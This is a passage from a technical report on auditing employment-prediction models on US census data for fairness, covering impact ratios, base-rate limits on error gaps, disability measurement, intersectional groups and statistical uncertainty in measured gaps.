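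The three trained models fail the rule, with impact ratios by race of 0.72 or 0.73. The correct answers fail it too, so the models' failure is poor evidence of a defect, and it does not show anything about any employer.

The perfect predictor's result depends on which groups the auditor compares, even though the labels and predictions stay the same. Multiracial Americans are young on average, and many of those in the test set are children, which lowers the group's base rate. If the auditor leaves out multiracial people, Black people have the lowest rate, 38.3%, and the ratio rises to 0.78. Comparing only White and Black people gives 0.84, which passes.

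Base rates don't fully determine a real model's selection rates, however, because the model has to turn scores into yes or no. The gap and the impact ratio together reveal the two extreme selection rates:

highest selection rate = demographic-parity gap / (1 − impact ratio)

For the neural network by sex, this gives a higher rate of 0.0390/0.0777, or 50.2%, and a lower rate of 46.3%. The higher rate almost certainly belongs to men, as in the labels. If so, the network's selection rate exceeds the actual employment rate by 1.5 points for men and 4.1 points for women, and these errors make its impact ratio of 0.92 look better than the perfect predictor's 0.87.

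A cutoff can hide or exaggerate a difference in employment even when the scores are accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 women and 85 of 100 men work, and the model's inputs don't distinguish between people of the same sex. Every woman gets a score of 0.70 and every man 0.85. A cutoff of 0.5 selects all 200 people, so the 15-point difference in employment disappears from the selection rates, and the model is wrong about 30 women and 15 men. If 45 of the women and 55 of the men worked, the same cutoff would select every man and no women, turning a 10-point difference in employment into a 100-point gap in selection rates.

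Real data are less extreme, but a model can still widen a gap in this way, and Zhang and Chu's audit of the income task may be an example. In the test set, 48.3% of Asian workers earned more than $50,000, compared with 19.6% of workers in the "some other race" category, so a perfect predictor would have an impact ratio of 0.41. The three trained models had ratios between 0.26 and 0.33, which means they widened the gap. Few people in the lower-paid group are likely to have scores above the cutoff, so the models select a smaller share of them than actually earn that much. On employment, the models roughly reproduce the existing gap by race.

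### Chouldechova's identity

A perfect predictor has no error gap, but for every other model the base rates also constrain the errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who studied scores for predicting reoffending, expressed this constraint in 2017 as an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier.

The derivation needs only counting. Write p for a group's base rate, N for its size, and TPR, FPR and PPV for its true-positive rate, false-positive rate and positive predictive value. The model correctly selects TPR × p × N people and wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p) × N. The positive predictive value fixes the proportion between these numbers: for each correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 0.80, for instance, there is one wrong selection for every four correct ones. Therefore:

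FPR × (1 − p) × N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × p × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p/(1 − p) can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The table shows this for the women and men in the California test set, assuming PPV and TPR are both 0.80 for each sex.

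| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 16,234 | 18,181 |
| Not employed | 22,213 | 19,135 |
| Correctly selected: 80% of the employed | 12,987 | 14,545 |
| Wrongly selected: one for every four correct | 3,247 | 3,636 |
| False-positive rate | 14.6% | 19.0% |

The model is thus more likely to wrongly predict employment for a man without a job than for a woman without one, although it is equally reliable for both sexes by two other measures. The auditor could demand equal false-positive rates, but lowering the men's rate to 14.6% would change either the PPV for men or the share of employed men the model recognizes. The model could keep recognizing 80% of employed men only if its PPV for men rose to 83.9%. If the PPV stayed at 80%, the model would recognize only 61.5% of employed men.

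*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with a larger difference between groups. A calibrated score with a common cutoff of 0.50 has similar PPVs in the two groups, 73.1% and 68.5%, but false-positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to 26.9% and brings its true-positive rate close to the first group's. The identity implies that the second group's PPV then falls to about 54%.

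The identity is only arithmetic and should not serve as a general excuse for error gaps. The gap shrinks as the model improves. If PPV and TPR were 0.95 for each sex instead of 0.80, the false-positive rates would be 3.7% for women and 4.8% for men, a difference of 1.1 points instead of 4.4. PPVs can also differ by sex. The large language model in Zhang and Chu's audit has a PPV of about 65% for women and 70% for men, calculated from its other rates. This difference offsets most of the difference in base rates, so the model's false-positive rates are only two points apart.

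The gap also varies between the trained models. Logistic regression has an equalized-odds gap of 11.5 points by sex and the neural network has one of 6.2 points, on a test set with identical base rates. At least five points of logistic regression's gap were avoidable, since another ordinary model had a gap that much smaller.

### Why more data did not shrink the gap

A common remedy for unequal error rates is to collect more data, especially on the groups that a model serves badly. This has worked for face recognition. After researchers exposed high error rates for darker-skinned people, IBM retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold drop in errors for that group, according to Ding and colleagues.

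"Retiring Adult" found no such improvement on census data. It compared boosted trees trained on its reconstruction of the 1994 data behind UCI Adult with boosted trees trained on ACSIncome for 2018, a much larger and newer dataset. Both models predict whether income is above $50,000.

| | 1994 data | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True-positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
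| True-positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Difference, in points | 11.5 | 14.8 |

With 32 times as many records, the model recognized more high earners in both groups, but the gap between the groups grew. This comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because the surveys differ, they are 24 years apart, and $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994 than in 2018. A better test would train the same model on growing samples from a single year. The comparison does show that a large, recent and carefully collected dataset can produce a bigger gap than a small, old one.

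The stronger argument is that more data cannot reduce error below a minimum set by the inputs, which statisticians call the Bayes error rate. A clear photograph contains nearly everything needed to recognize a face, so this minimum is close to zero, and with enough examples errors can approach zero for everyone. But sixteen census answers are not enough to determine whether a person worked last week. Suppose that 60 of 100 women who gave identical answers are employed, as are 90 of 100 men who gave a different set of identical answers. The best prediction is "employed" for everyone in both groups, which is wrong for 40 women and 10 men. With a million records, the model could estimate the 60% and 90% rates more precisely, but its predictions would be wrong just as often.

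More records help when a model has seen too few people from a group to learn that group's pattern. In California, this is most likely for the smallest racial group, which makes up 1.3% of the test set. Once the model has enough records, adding more does little, and only a new column that separates workers from nonworkers could lower the minimum error. Ding and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop expecting future datasets to remove disparities and decide openly how to distribute a model's errors.

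### When unequal performance need not mean an unfair model

An auditor can't treat unequal performance as proof of a fault if even the best possible model makes unequal errors. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general terms in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They examine how an optimal model, one that gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the inputs, would perform in groups that differ in specified ways. Optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of their cases.

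The cases depend on the direction of causation. Schooling affects whether a person has a job, so the input causes the outcome. A person may move because of a new job, in which case the outcome causes the input. The table lists the four simple cases, with invented examples from employment.

| Case | How the groups differ | Example | The best blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs cause the outcome) | The mix of inputs | One group is younger, but at any given age both are equally likely to work | Is calibrated in each group and as good as an aware model |
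| Outcome shift (inputs cause the outcome) | The chance of the outcome for the same inputs | Mothers are less likely to work than fathers who give the same answers | Overestimates one group and underestimates the other |
| Label shift (outcome causes the inputs) | The base rate | Fewer people in one group work, but workers in both groups give similar answers, and so do nonworkers | Has equal error rates, but the same score means different chances |
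| Presentation shift (outcome causes the inputs) | The inputs that go with a given outcome | A new job often leads to a move in one group and rarely in the other | Is miscalibrated, with unequal error rates in general |

Pfohl and colleagues also combine these into complex shifts, in which the groups differ in both respects. An optimal group-aware model is calibrated in every case, but its error rates generally differ between groups. The structure of the shift alone guarantees equal error rates only under label shift, and only for a model that does not use group membership. Accurate models will therefore seldom satisfy an auditor who requires equal error rates everywhere.

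For ACSEmployment, sex probably comes closest to outcome shift. Men and women have similar ages and schooling, but a married man and a married woman who are both 35 and otherwise gave the same survey answers do not have the same chance of being at work. Race looks more like a complex shift, because racial groups differ in age, schooling and citizenship, and perhaps also in their chance of having a job when all of these are equal. These are guesses from general knowledge, since the causal structure can't be read directly from the survey data.

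#### The proposed check

To find out whether a difference in makeup accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation". The auditor picks a control variable, such as the inputs, and reweights the whole population until that variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest. The test statistic for a group a is

T(a) = performance in group a − performance in the reweighted population

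A person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same value of the control variable belongs to group a. If T(a) is close to zero, the control variable explains the difference in performance.

Suppose a model is right for 95% of retired people and 75% of people of working age, and half the population is retired. Its overall accuracy is 85%. Retired people make up 20% of group B, so accuracy in the reweighted population is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%. If the model is right for 79% of group B, T is zero, and the group's lower accuracy comes entirely from its age mix. If the model is right for 72%, a difference of seven points remains, and the auditor should look for a cause other than age.

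The choice of control variable determines what the check tests:

- Controlling for the inputs of a blind model tests whether the group still carries information about the outcome once the inputs are known. A T far from zero indicates that it does.
- Controlling for the outcome tests whether employed people, and people without jobs, get similar scores whatever their group.
- Controlling for the model's score tests whether the same score means the same chance in each group.

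Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on two other Folktables tasks, with groups by race and ethnicity. For public health insurance, adding the group to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs generally did not explain the differences in performance. For income, adding the group helped less, and differences in the inputs explained more of the differences in performance. The check on scores also showed that, in the income model, a given score corresponded to a different chance of the outcome for people in the "other" category than for the population as a whole. Adding race as an input didn't correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the category had too few records for the joint model to fit it well.

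These results would need a new test before being applied to employment, but they show how the method can add to Zhang and Chu's figures. An equalized-odds gap of 9 points by race could come from a nearly optimal model or a badly fitted one, and checking calibration for each racial group would help to tell which.

#### What the checks cannot settle

A reassuring T doesn't show that a model is good. Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs have the same chance of a job in every group, and a blind model gives them the same score. Controlling for the inputs then yields zero, however bad the model is. If the model predicts poorly for people without a high-school diploma, and one group has many such people, the check makes the group's poor results look like a consequence of its makeup, though a better model might have served it well. Calibration has a similar weakness, because a model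 can be calibrated even if it gives every member of a group the group's average chance of a job. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend using their method alongside ordinary comparisons between groups, as a supplement.

The method also requires some people in different groups to have similar inputs. If the inputs are enough to predict a person's group almost perfectly, a model that isn't given the group will make much the same predictions as one that is, and controlling for the inputs will appear to explain the whole gap, whatever its causes. This is a concern for race in census data, where several inputs can serve as proxies.

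The records must also represent the people of interest, and the label must be right. A model that learns the default label, which counts women on maternity leave as not employed, will seem accurate and calibrated for women. Reweighting the same records cannot reveal this mistake, so an auditor needs information from outside the data to find it.

Explaining a gap does not necessarily justify it. Suppose that controlling for schooling and marital status brings T to zero for Black women. The inputs then explain the gap arithmetically, but if poor schools or the cost of childcare produced the differences in those inputs, the injustice lies in the inputs instead of the model. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting the outcome as accurately as possible for every group serves fairness. That assumption is defensible for a program that offers help to people likely to be out of work, because a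 more accurate model directs the help better. It is much harder to defend for a tool that ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble people who already have jobs. Such a tool would favor whichever groups employers have favored before, and it could do so while passing every check.

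## Measuring gaps by disability and across combined groups

Employment differs far more by disability than by race or sex. In 2025, fewer than one in four Americans with a disability had a job, compared with almost two in three of those without one. An audit of ACSEmployment by disability will therefore find a large gap no matter how good the model is, and the size of that gap depends heavily on who counts as disabled.

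### Six questions and one flag

The ACS asks six yes-or-no questions about difficulties. The table summarizes each question, names the PUMS column that holds the answer, and shows whether ACSEmployment passes that column to the model. The last column shows how common each difficulty is among disabled people. Those figures come from Bixby's (2024) dissertation, *Deconstructing Disability-Based Socioeconomic Inequality*, which uses ACS records of US-born people aged 25 to 64 from 2008 to 2019.

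| Difficulty | What the question asks about | PUMS column | In ACSEmployment | Share of disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Deafness or serious difficulty hearing | DEAR | Yes | 20.6% |
| Vision | Blindness or serious difficulty seeing, even with glasses | DEYE | Yes | 17.6% |
| Cognition | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions | DREM | Yes | 41.6% |
| Walking | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | DPHY | No | 52.9% |
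| Self-care | Difficulty dressing or bathing | DDRS | No | 18.7% |
| Independent living | Difficulty doing errands alone | DOUT | No | 35.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because almost half of disabled people report several difficulties. The Census Bureau combines the answers into one column, DIS, which is coded 1 for anyone who answers yes to at least one question, so a deaf accountant and a man with advanced dementia have the same code.

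ACSEmployment includes DIS but has no separate column for difficulty walking, the most common type. If an auditor removes DIS, the remaining inputs don't directly identify people whose only difficulty is walking. With DIS included, a DIS code of 1 and negative answers in the three difficulty columns show that a person has at least one of the other three difficulties. The full PUMS file has all six columns, so an auditor can use the three that ACSEmployment omits as audit labels. An auditor can also check base rates against published ACS tables, which break down employment by all six difficulties for people aged 18 to 64, as the column list in Census Reporter's *Table C18120* shows.

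The questions cover difficulty with activities, not diagnoses, so they miss many people whom disability law may protect. Someone with epilepsy, chronic pain, depression or a stammer can truthfully answer no to all six. The file then puts that person in the comparison group, so an audit that uses DIS cannot show how a model treats people with these conditions.

In October 2023 the Census Bureau proposed replacing its disability questions, starting in 2025, with a set developed by the Washington Group, a United Nations body on disability statistics. Respondents would have graded each difficulty on a four-step scale, and only the two most severe answers would have counted as a disability. In the Bureau's test, the change cut the share of people counted as having a disability from 13.9% to 8.1%. Disability advocates objected that the statistics would miss millions of disabled people, and the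 Bureau received more than 12,000 comments. In February 2024 it decided to keep the existing questions for 2025.

The narrower definition would also have changed audit results by moving people with milder difficulties into the comparison group. They are probably more likely to work than people with severe difficulties, so the employment rate among those still counted as disabled would fall and the measured gap would widen, even if nobody gained or lost a job.

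### Why a perfect predictor fails by disability

The latest official rates are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026). They come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that uses much the same six questions. The rates average 11 months of 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the October survey. In the table, the ratio is the impact ratio of a perfect predictor, which selects each group at its actual employment rate. The last row uses Bixby's figures from the ACS.

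| Population | Employed, with a disability | Employed, without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 and over, 2025 | 22.8% | 65.2% | 0.35 |
| Aged 16 to 64, 2025 | 38.1% | 74.8% | 0.51 |
| Aged 65 and over, 2025 | 7.8% | 22.8% | 0.34 |
| Labor force aged 16 and over, 2025 | 91.7% | 95.9% | 0.96 |
| US-born, aged 25 to 64, 2008–2019 | 33.5% | 78.7% | 0.43 |

The perfect predictor in California fell just short of the four-fifths threshold by race, and passed when the auditor compared only White and Black people. It failed by a wide margin by disability in every population above except the labor force.

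Age explains part of the gap. Half of people with a disability are 65 or over, compared with 18% of other people. If 18% of disabled people were 65 or over, and their employment rates above and below that age stayed the same, 32.5% of them would have jobs instead of 22.8%. The age difference therefore accounts for about 10 of the 42 percentage points. Finer age bands might explain more, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found lower employment among disabled people in every age group and at every level of schooling.

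The rates for ACSEmployment will differ somewhat. The benchmark includes people in institutions, whom the official figures leave out, and it labels workers on sick leave "not employed", while the official figures count them as employed. Both differences probably widen the gap. The benchmark also includes children, which narrows the gap because most children have no disability and so lower the comparison group's employment rate. If the 2025 population also included 60 million children under 16, 5% of them disabled, the employment rates would fall to 21.0% for disabled people and 52.6% for everyone else, and the ratio would rise from 0.35 to 0.40.

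A model could pass the four-fifths rule among people aged 16 to 64 only by making many mistakes. If it selected 74.8% of people without a disability, it would have to select at least 59.8% of people with one. Only 38.1% of people with a disability are employed, so at least about 22 of every 100 would be falsely predicted to be employed. The model could instead select fewer people without a disability, but it would then miss more than a third of the workers among them.

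A group's base rate also constrains its false-positive rate, through Chouldechova's identity, described in the previous section. If a model has a true-positive rate and a positive predictive value of 90% in both groups, its false-positive rate must be 6.2% for people aged 16 to 64 with a disability and 29.7% for those without. Under the same assumptions, the rates for women and men in the California test set are 7.3% and 9.5%. An equalized-odds gap between people with and without a disability may therefore be close to unavoidable, even at a size that would be alarming between women and men.

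#### What the failure means

The four-fifths rule compares rates among people who apply for something, but most people in this comparison are not applying for jobs. About 75% of people with a disability are outside the labor force, and about 3% of those want a job. If the audit covers only the labor force, the perfect predictor's ratio rises to 0.96. Adding everyone outside the labor force who wants a job lowers it to about 0.90, still above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

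The passing ratio doesn't prove equal treatment either. The unemployment rate of disabled people was 8.3%, double the 4.1% of other people, but this difference barely shows in a ratio of two high employment rates. People also leave the labor force for reasons that may be unjust. Bixby lists employers who refuse accommodations, low expectations in schools, and benefit programs that limit how much a recipient may save or earn. The dissertation's comparison of groups doesn't show how much each factor contributes, but a later chapter shows that the employment gap by disability varies widely between states, mainly because the employment of disabled people does. Health alone is unlikely to explain that pattern, since state policies and job markets also differ.

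A low impact ratio by disability on ACSEmployment therefore reflects the lower employment rate of disabled Americans, and is not by itself a finding about any model. As with race, an auditor can assess the model only by comparing its selection rates with the base rates, and its errors with those of other models on the same records. A model used to direct job-search help should predict employment less often for disabled people, but the same predictions would do harm if an employer used them to choose whom to interview.

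The label "employed" also covers jobs with different hours, since it includes anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. About 30% of workers with a disability usually work part time, compared with 17% of other workers. Equal true-positive rates for the two groups would therefore not show that their jobs were equally good.

### Published results and three ways to form groups

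Researchers have seldom audited this task by disability. One exception is ABCFair, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, which audits ACSEmployment by disability together with sex, age, marital status and race.

ABCFair's measure differs from the demographic-parity gap. Defrance and colleagues divide each group's rate by the overall rate, subtract 1, and report the largest result, ignoring its sign:

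violation = largest value of |group rate / overall rate − 1|

A perfect predictor of employment in 2025 has an overall rate of 59.7%. The violation is 0.62 for people with a disability and 0.09 for people without, so the result is the larger value, 0.62. A small group's rate is usually further from the overall rate than a large group's, because the large group accounts for most of the overall rate.

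With several protected attributes, the result also depends on how the auditor forms the groups. ABCFair offers three formats:

- The binary format has two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged.
- The parallel format checks each attribute separately and reports the largest violation, wherever it occurs.
- The intersectional format treats each combination of attributes as its own group, such as disabled Black women.

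Employment rates from Bixby's data show how much the choice can matter. Among people aged 25 to 44 without a disability, 88.0% of White men, 78.0% of White women, 71.0% of Black men and 76.5% of Black women had jobs. If, for simplicity, the four groups were the same size, the overall rate would be 78.4%, and a perfect predictor's predictions would match all of these rates.

| Comparison | Selection rates | Violation |
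|---|---|---|
| By sex alone | Men 79.5%, women 77.2% | 0.01 |
| By race alone (binary) | White 83.0%, Black 73.7% | 0.06 |
| Sex and race in parallel | The two comparisons above | 0.06 |
| Sex and race combined (intersectional) | 71.0% to 88.0% | 0.12 |

The gap by sex nearly vanishes because White men work more than White women, while Black men work less than Black women. The intersectional violation cannot be smaller than the parallel one when both use the same categories. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so some subgroup must be at least as far from the overall rate as the group is.

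Defrance and colleagues report results for only one census task, predicting public health insurance, and they audit it for sex, age and race but not disability. They tested the same ordinary neural network, with no attempt to reduce bias, and changed only the grouping. The violations in its average scores were 0.05 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 for combined groups.

Their figures for yes-or-no decisions look odd, with a violation of 0.50 in parallel but 0.31 for combined groups. They may have swapped the two numbers, but the treatment of age could also explain the difference. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie explain in their *Supplementary material* (2024) that they split age in two at the average for combined groups. Finer age groups in the parallel format could produce a larger violation there.

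The ACSEmployment results are in the project's code repository, not in the paper or its appendix. Even a similar figure for that task would give only an upper limit on the disability gap, because the largest of the five violations might be for another attribute, such as marital status, since widowed people are mostly old and seldom work. No published study appears to give true-positive and false-positive rates on ACSEmployment for disability alone. Anyone with the PUMS file could calculate them by grouping a model's predictions by DIS.

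An audit by race is a poor substitute for one by disability. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) examined an employment model on Californian data from 2014. It used a second model to guess each person's racial group from how much each input had contributed to their prediction. The guesses scored between 0.55 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Citizenship and schooling were among the inputs that helped distinguish the groups, but difficulty with hearing or seeing did not. Those two inputs may still strongly affect predictions for deaf and blind people, which a comparison of racial groups isn't designed to detect.

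### Employment in combined groups

Bixby divided 16.3 million ACS records into 40 groups by disability, race or ethnicity, sex and age. The dissertation reports the share without work, including people outside the labor force, and the table converts this to the share employed. These are base rates, not model results, but a perfect predictor would reproduce them.

| Group | 25–44, no disability | 25–44, disability | 45–64, no disability | 45–64, disability |
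|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 88.0% | 43.9% | 82.2% | 36.2% |
| White women | 78.0% | 38.8% | 72.4% | 30.2% |
| Black men | 71.0% | 25.9% | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Black women | 76.5% | 35.2% | 72.0% | 25.1% |
| Hispanic men | 82.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 29.5% |
| Hispanic women | 74.3% | 37.9% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men | 85.8% | 44.7% | 82.3% | 41.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 81.1% | 46.7% | 74.4% | 34.9% |
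| American Indian or Alaska Native men | 67.4% | 31.5% | 67.7% | 28.2% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native women | 65.6% | 32.1% | 65.5% | 25.2% |

Disability matters more here than any other attribute. The disabled group with the highest employment rate, Asian or Pacific Islander women aged 25 to 44, is almost 19 points below the nondisabled group with the lowest. Across all 40 groups, a perfect predictor would have an impact ratio of 0.23 (20.7/88.0), compared with 0.43 for disability alone.

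The employment gap associated with one attribute depends on the others. The gap between people with and without a disability is 49 points for Hispanic men aged 45 to 64 and 34 points for American Indian or Alaska Native women aged 25 to 44. Being male is associated with higher employment among White people and lower employment among Black people. A plain logistic regression adds the same contribution for sex whatever a person's race, so it cannot represent this reversal for people who are otherwise alike. It may overpredict employment for Black men and underpredict it for Black women, and separate audits by race and by sex could miss both errors.

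Dividing the data this finely soon leaves too few people in each group for reliable estimates. Zhang and Chu's California test set has 3,771 Black people. Official figures show that 14% of Black people aged 16 and over have a disability. At that rate, the test set would include about 530 disabled Black people, perhaps half of them men. If one in four of those men were employed, their true-positive rate would be based on about 66 people, before any division by age or type of disability. With five racial groups, ABCFair's full set of attributes for ACSEmployment would produce 200 combinations, many of them nearly empty.

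Pooling several years of data helps, and the disability questions have stayed comparable since 2008, so Bixby combined 12 years. Even so, the 95% interval for the employment rate of disabled Asian or Pacific Islander women aged 25 to 44 runs from 44.4% to 49.0%, while the interval for White men of that age without a disability is about a tenth of a percentage point wide.

### Why disability is harder to audit than race or sex

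More records would make these estimates more stable, but they would not solve the problem that Trewin (2018) considers most important. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin argues that disabled people do not share a common pattern. Their conditions differ in kind and severity, often change over time, and can occur together. A learning algorithm fits patterns shared by many people and may treat unusual cases as noise. Training data can easily be balanced by sex but not by disability, because no dataset can hold enough examples of each form and degree of disability.

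The ACS disability flag, DIS, groups together people with different kinds of disability. Bixby found that people with hearing or vision difficulties were more likely to work than people with other disabilities, though much less likely than people with none. A model could work well for deaf people and badly for people with cognitive difficulties, and the average for DIS would not show the difference.

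Trewin imagines a thousand people applying for a job, 50 of them disabled. Each takes an online test, and an automated system uses the results, résumés and application letters to choose 20 people for interview. Five applicants use a magnifier or a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. The test does not work properly with these tools, so these applicants take longer to answer. If the system treats slow answers as a sign of low skill, it will reject all five, even though it has no record of their disability.

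Comparing selection rates can miss a test that doesn't work with assistive tools. The system selects 20 applicants, or 2%, so equal rates require it to select one of the 50 disabled applicants. It can do this by choosing one of the 45 who don't use assistive tools. Checking the other five separately would not help much, because even if each had a fair 2% chance, there would be a 90% chance that none of them got an interview. An auditor would find the fault more easily by taking the test with a screen reader than by studying the results.

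A lower cutoff for all disabled applicants would be a poor remedy because it would also apply to the 45 who had no trouble with the test. The five need an accessible test, more time, or a score that ignores speed. Other applicants may need a sign-language interpreter, for example. Race and sex do not usually call for such individual adjustments, and ACSEmployment has no column recording whether a person receives them. Two blind people of the same age and schooling can match on every input, in which case the model must give them the same prediction, even if one has an employer who provides suitable software and the other was refused it.

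Auditors outside the benchmark also struggle to learn who is disabled. Many applicants, with good reason, don't disclose a disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26% fewer positive replies from employers, though neither condition was likely to affect the work. US law also restricts what employers may ask applicants. The ACS has an advantage because answering is compulsory and the replies are confidential. An employer that repeated the benchmark audit would usually lack the disability data the audit requires.

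For such cases, Trewin suggests checking whether similar applicants get similar results. An auditor might compare people with equal experience and test scores, ignoring how long they took on the test, and would not need to know who has a disability. But bias can return if disability affects any measure used to define "similar". Trewin also proposes test cases that represent people with many different disabilities.

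*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) later put a version of this idea into practice by having the language model GPT-4 compare a résumé with a copy that added disability-related achievements, such as an award and a scholarship. GPT-4 tended to favor the version without them, even though they should have made the candidate stronger. Paired tests like this can be run without personal records and can cover one disability at a time. But they detect only bias triggered by what a résumé mentions, so they would not reveal the inaccessible test in Trewin's example.

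## Checking how firm a measured gap is

In the California audit, the neural network selected men 3.9 percentage points more often than women. That figure depends on which people were in the test set, on a single training run, and on choices such as whether to use the survey's weights. Zhang and Chu varied each of these. The trained models' gaps by race stayed above the study's five-point tolerance throughout, but some gaps by sex were close to that tolerance and crossed it.

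### How much a different sample would change the gap

The 95% intervals in the California results come from bootstrapping, which imitates new samples by reusing the one available. Zhang and Chu drew 75,763 records at random from the 75,763 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. They calculated the gap, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and discarded the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. For the neural network's gap by sex, the remaining values ran from 3.2 to 4.6 points. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from which records happened to be in the test set, since the model and the labels stay the same in every resample.

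For the rate of a single group, a formula gives almost the same interval:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of people)

The smallest racial group in the test set, American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, has 972 people, 414 of them employed. If a model correctly identifies 352 of the 414, its true-positive rate is 85.0%. The square root is then √(0.850 × 0.150 / 414), or 0.0175, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.4 points. The language model was tested on only 20,000 of the test records, which include 94 employed people from this group, so its margin at the same rate would be about twice as wide. The last row of the table assumes that the model identifies 90% of employed White people.

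| | Full test set | Language model's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Employed people in the group | 414 | 94 |
| Correctly identified (invented) | 352 | 80 |
| True-positive rate | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 95% interval | 81.6% to 88.5% | 77.9% to 92.3% |
| Shortfall from the White rate, in points | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.4) | 4.9 (−2.3 to 12.1) |

The full test set would show that the model recognizes fewer workers in this group, but the smaller sample could not rule out that it recognizes just as many.

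Auditors usually set a minimum group size to exclude groups whose intervals are too wide to be useful. Zhang and Chu require 100 test records and, for error rates, at least 30 employed people and 30 who are not. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, required only 25 records. Even with that lower minimum, only 6.6 of the nine race codes and 12.2 of the 18 combinations of race and sex qualified on average. These minimums exclude only the worst cases. In a group with 30 employed people, one changed prediction moves the true-positive rate by 3.3 percentage points, and the margin of error at a rate of 85% is about 13 points.

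A minimum share of the data, unlike a minimum count, excludes larger groups as the dataset grows. Tomar notes that New York City's rules for audits of automated hiring tools let auditors leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. The group of 972 people is 1.3% of the California test set, so an auditor following those rules could omit it even though it is large enough to reveal a five-point gap.

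### Why testing only the worst pair overstates significance

An auditor may want to test whether the two selection rates behind a demographic-parity gap differ by more than chance. The usual test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the true rates were equal, and researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The test assumes that the auditor chose the two groups before seeing the results, but the auditor has picked the pair that differs most out of the 15 pairs that six groups form.

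Suppose a model has the same true selection rate in six equally large groups. Testing one pair chosen in advance would show a significant difference 5% of the time, but testing the pair with the largest observed gap would show one about 37% of the time. That gap would also overstate the true gap of zero, by about four percentage points on average if each group had 972 people and a true selection rate of 45%.

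The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of pairs. Zhang and Chu used the uncorrected worst-pair test in their main analysis to copy what an auditor might do. They acknowledge that its p-values are too small. The correction makes no practical difference for the neural network's gap by race, since the p-value is about 10⁻⁵⁶.

A few changed predictions matter much more in small groups. On another of the study's tasks, predicting whether patients would return to hospital, a small language model flagged 11 of the 43 Hispanic patients who were readmitted, and the difference from White patients was significant after correction (p = 0.03). Rounding numbers slightly differently changed two predictions, one in each group. That left 10 of the 43 flagged and raised the corrected p-value to 0.11.

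The worst-off group can also change from run to run. When Tomar reran an ordinary model with a different seed (the number that determines the random choices in a run), the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed 58% of the time. The reruns also drew different records, so this reflects sampling as well as training. An auditor who names the worst-off group should say how often it stays the same across reruns.

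### Survey weights

Folktables does not use the survey weights, although they can change a selection rate considerably. Suppose half the women in a sample represent 150 people each and the other half represent 50 each, and a model selects 40% of the first half and 60% of the second. Its selection rate for women is 50% without the weights and 45% with them.

Applying the weights raised the neural network's gap by sex from 3.90 to 5.40 points. No prediction changed, but the gap now exceeded the tolerance and lay outside the bootstrap interval of 3.2 to 4.6. Weighting thus moved the gap more than a new draw of records probably would have. For the 24-billion-parameter language model, weighting lowered the equalized-odds gap by sex from 5.15 to 3.53 points, turning a fail into a pass. Across the study's two census tasks, weighting changed 4 of 96 verdicts.

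The unweighted gap describes the test records, while the weighted gap estimates what the gap would be for California's population in 2018. To estimate the uncertainty of a weighted gap, Zhang and Chu recalculated it with each of 80 alternative sets of weights that the Census Bureau supplies. They added up the squared differences from the original gap and multiplied the sum by 4/80 to get the variance. They treat the result as a sensitivity check because it does not account for the random split between training and test records.

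Crossing the five-point tolerance has no legal meaning. Zhang and Chu use it only as a fixed line for checking whether a verdict changed. Of their criteria, only the four-fifths rule comes from regulation. Even a perfect predictor would fail the tolerance, because its gap by sex is 6.5 points.

### Chance in training

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training records. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, studied which of these choices changes a fairness gap most. They trained a small network 50 times in each of three set-ups, mainly on the Folktables income task, and measured the gap as the average of the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates.

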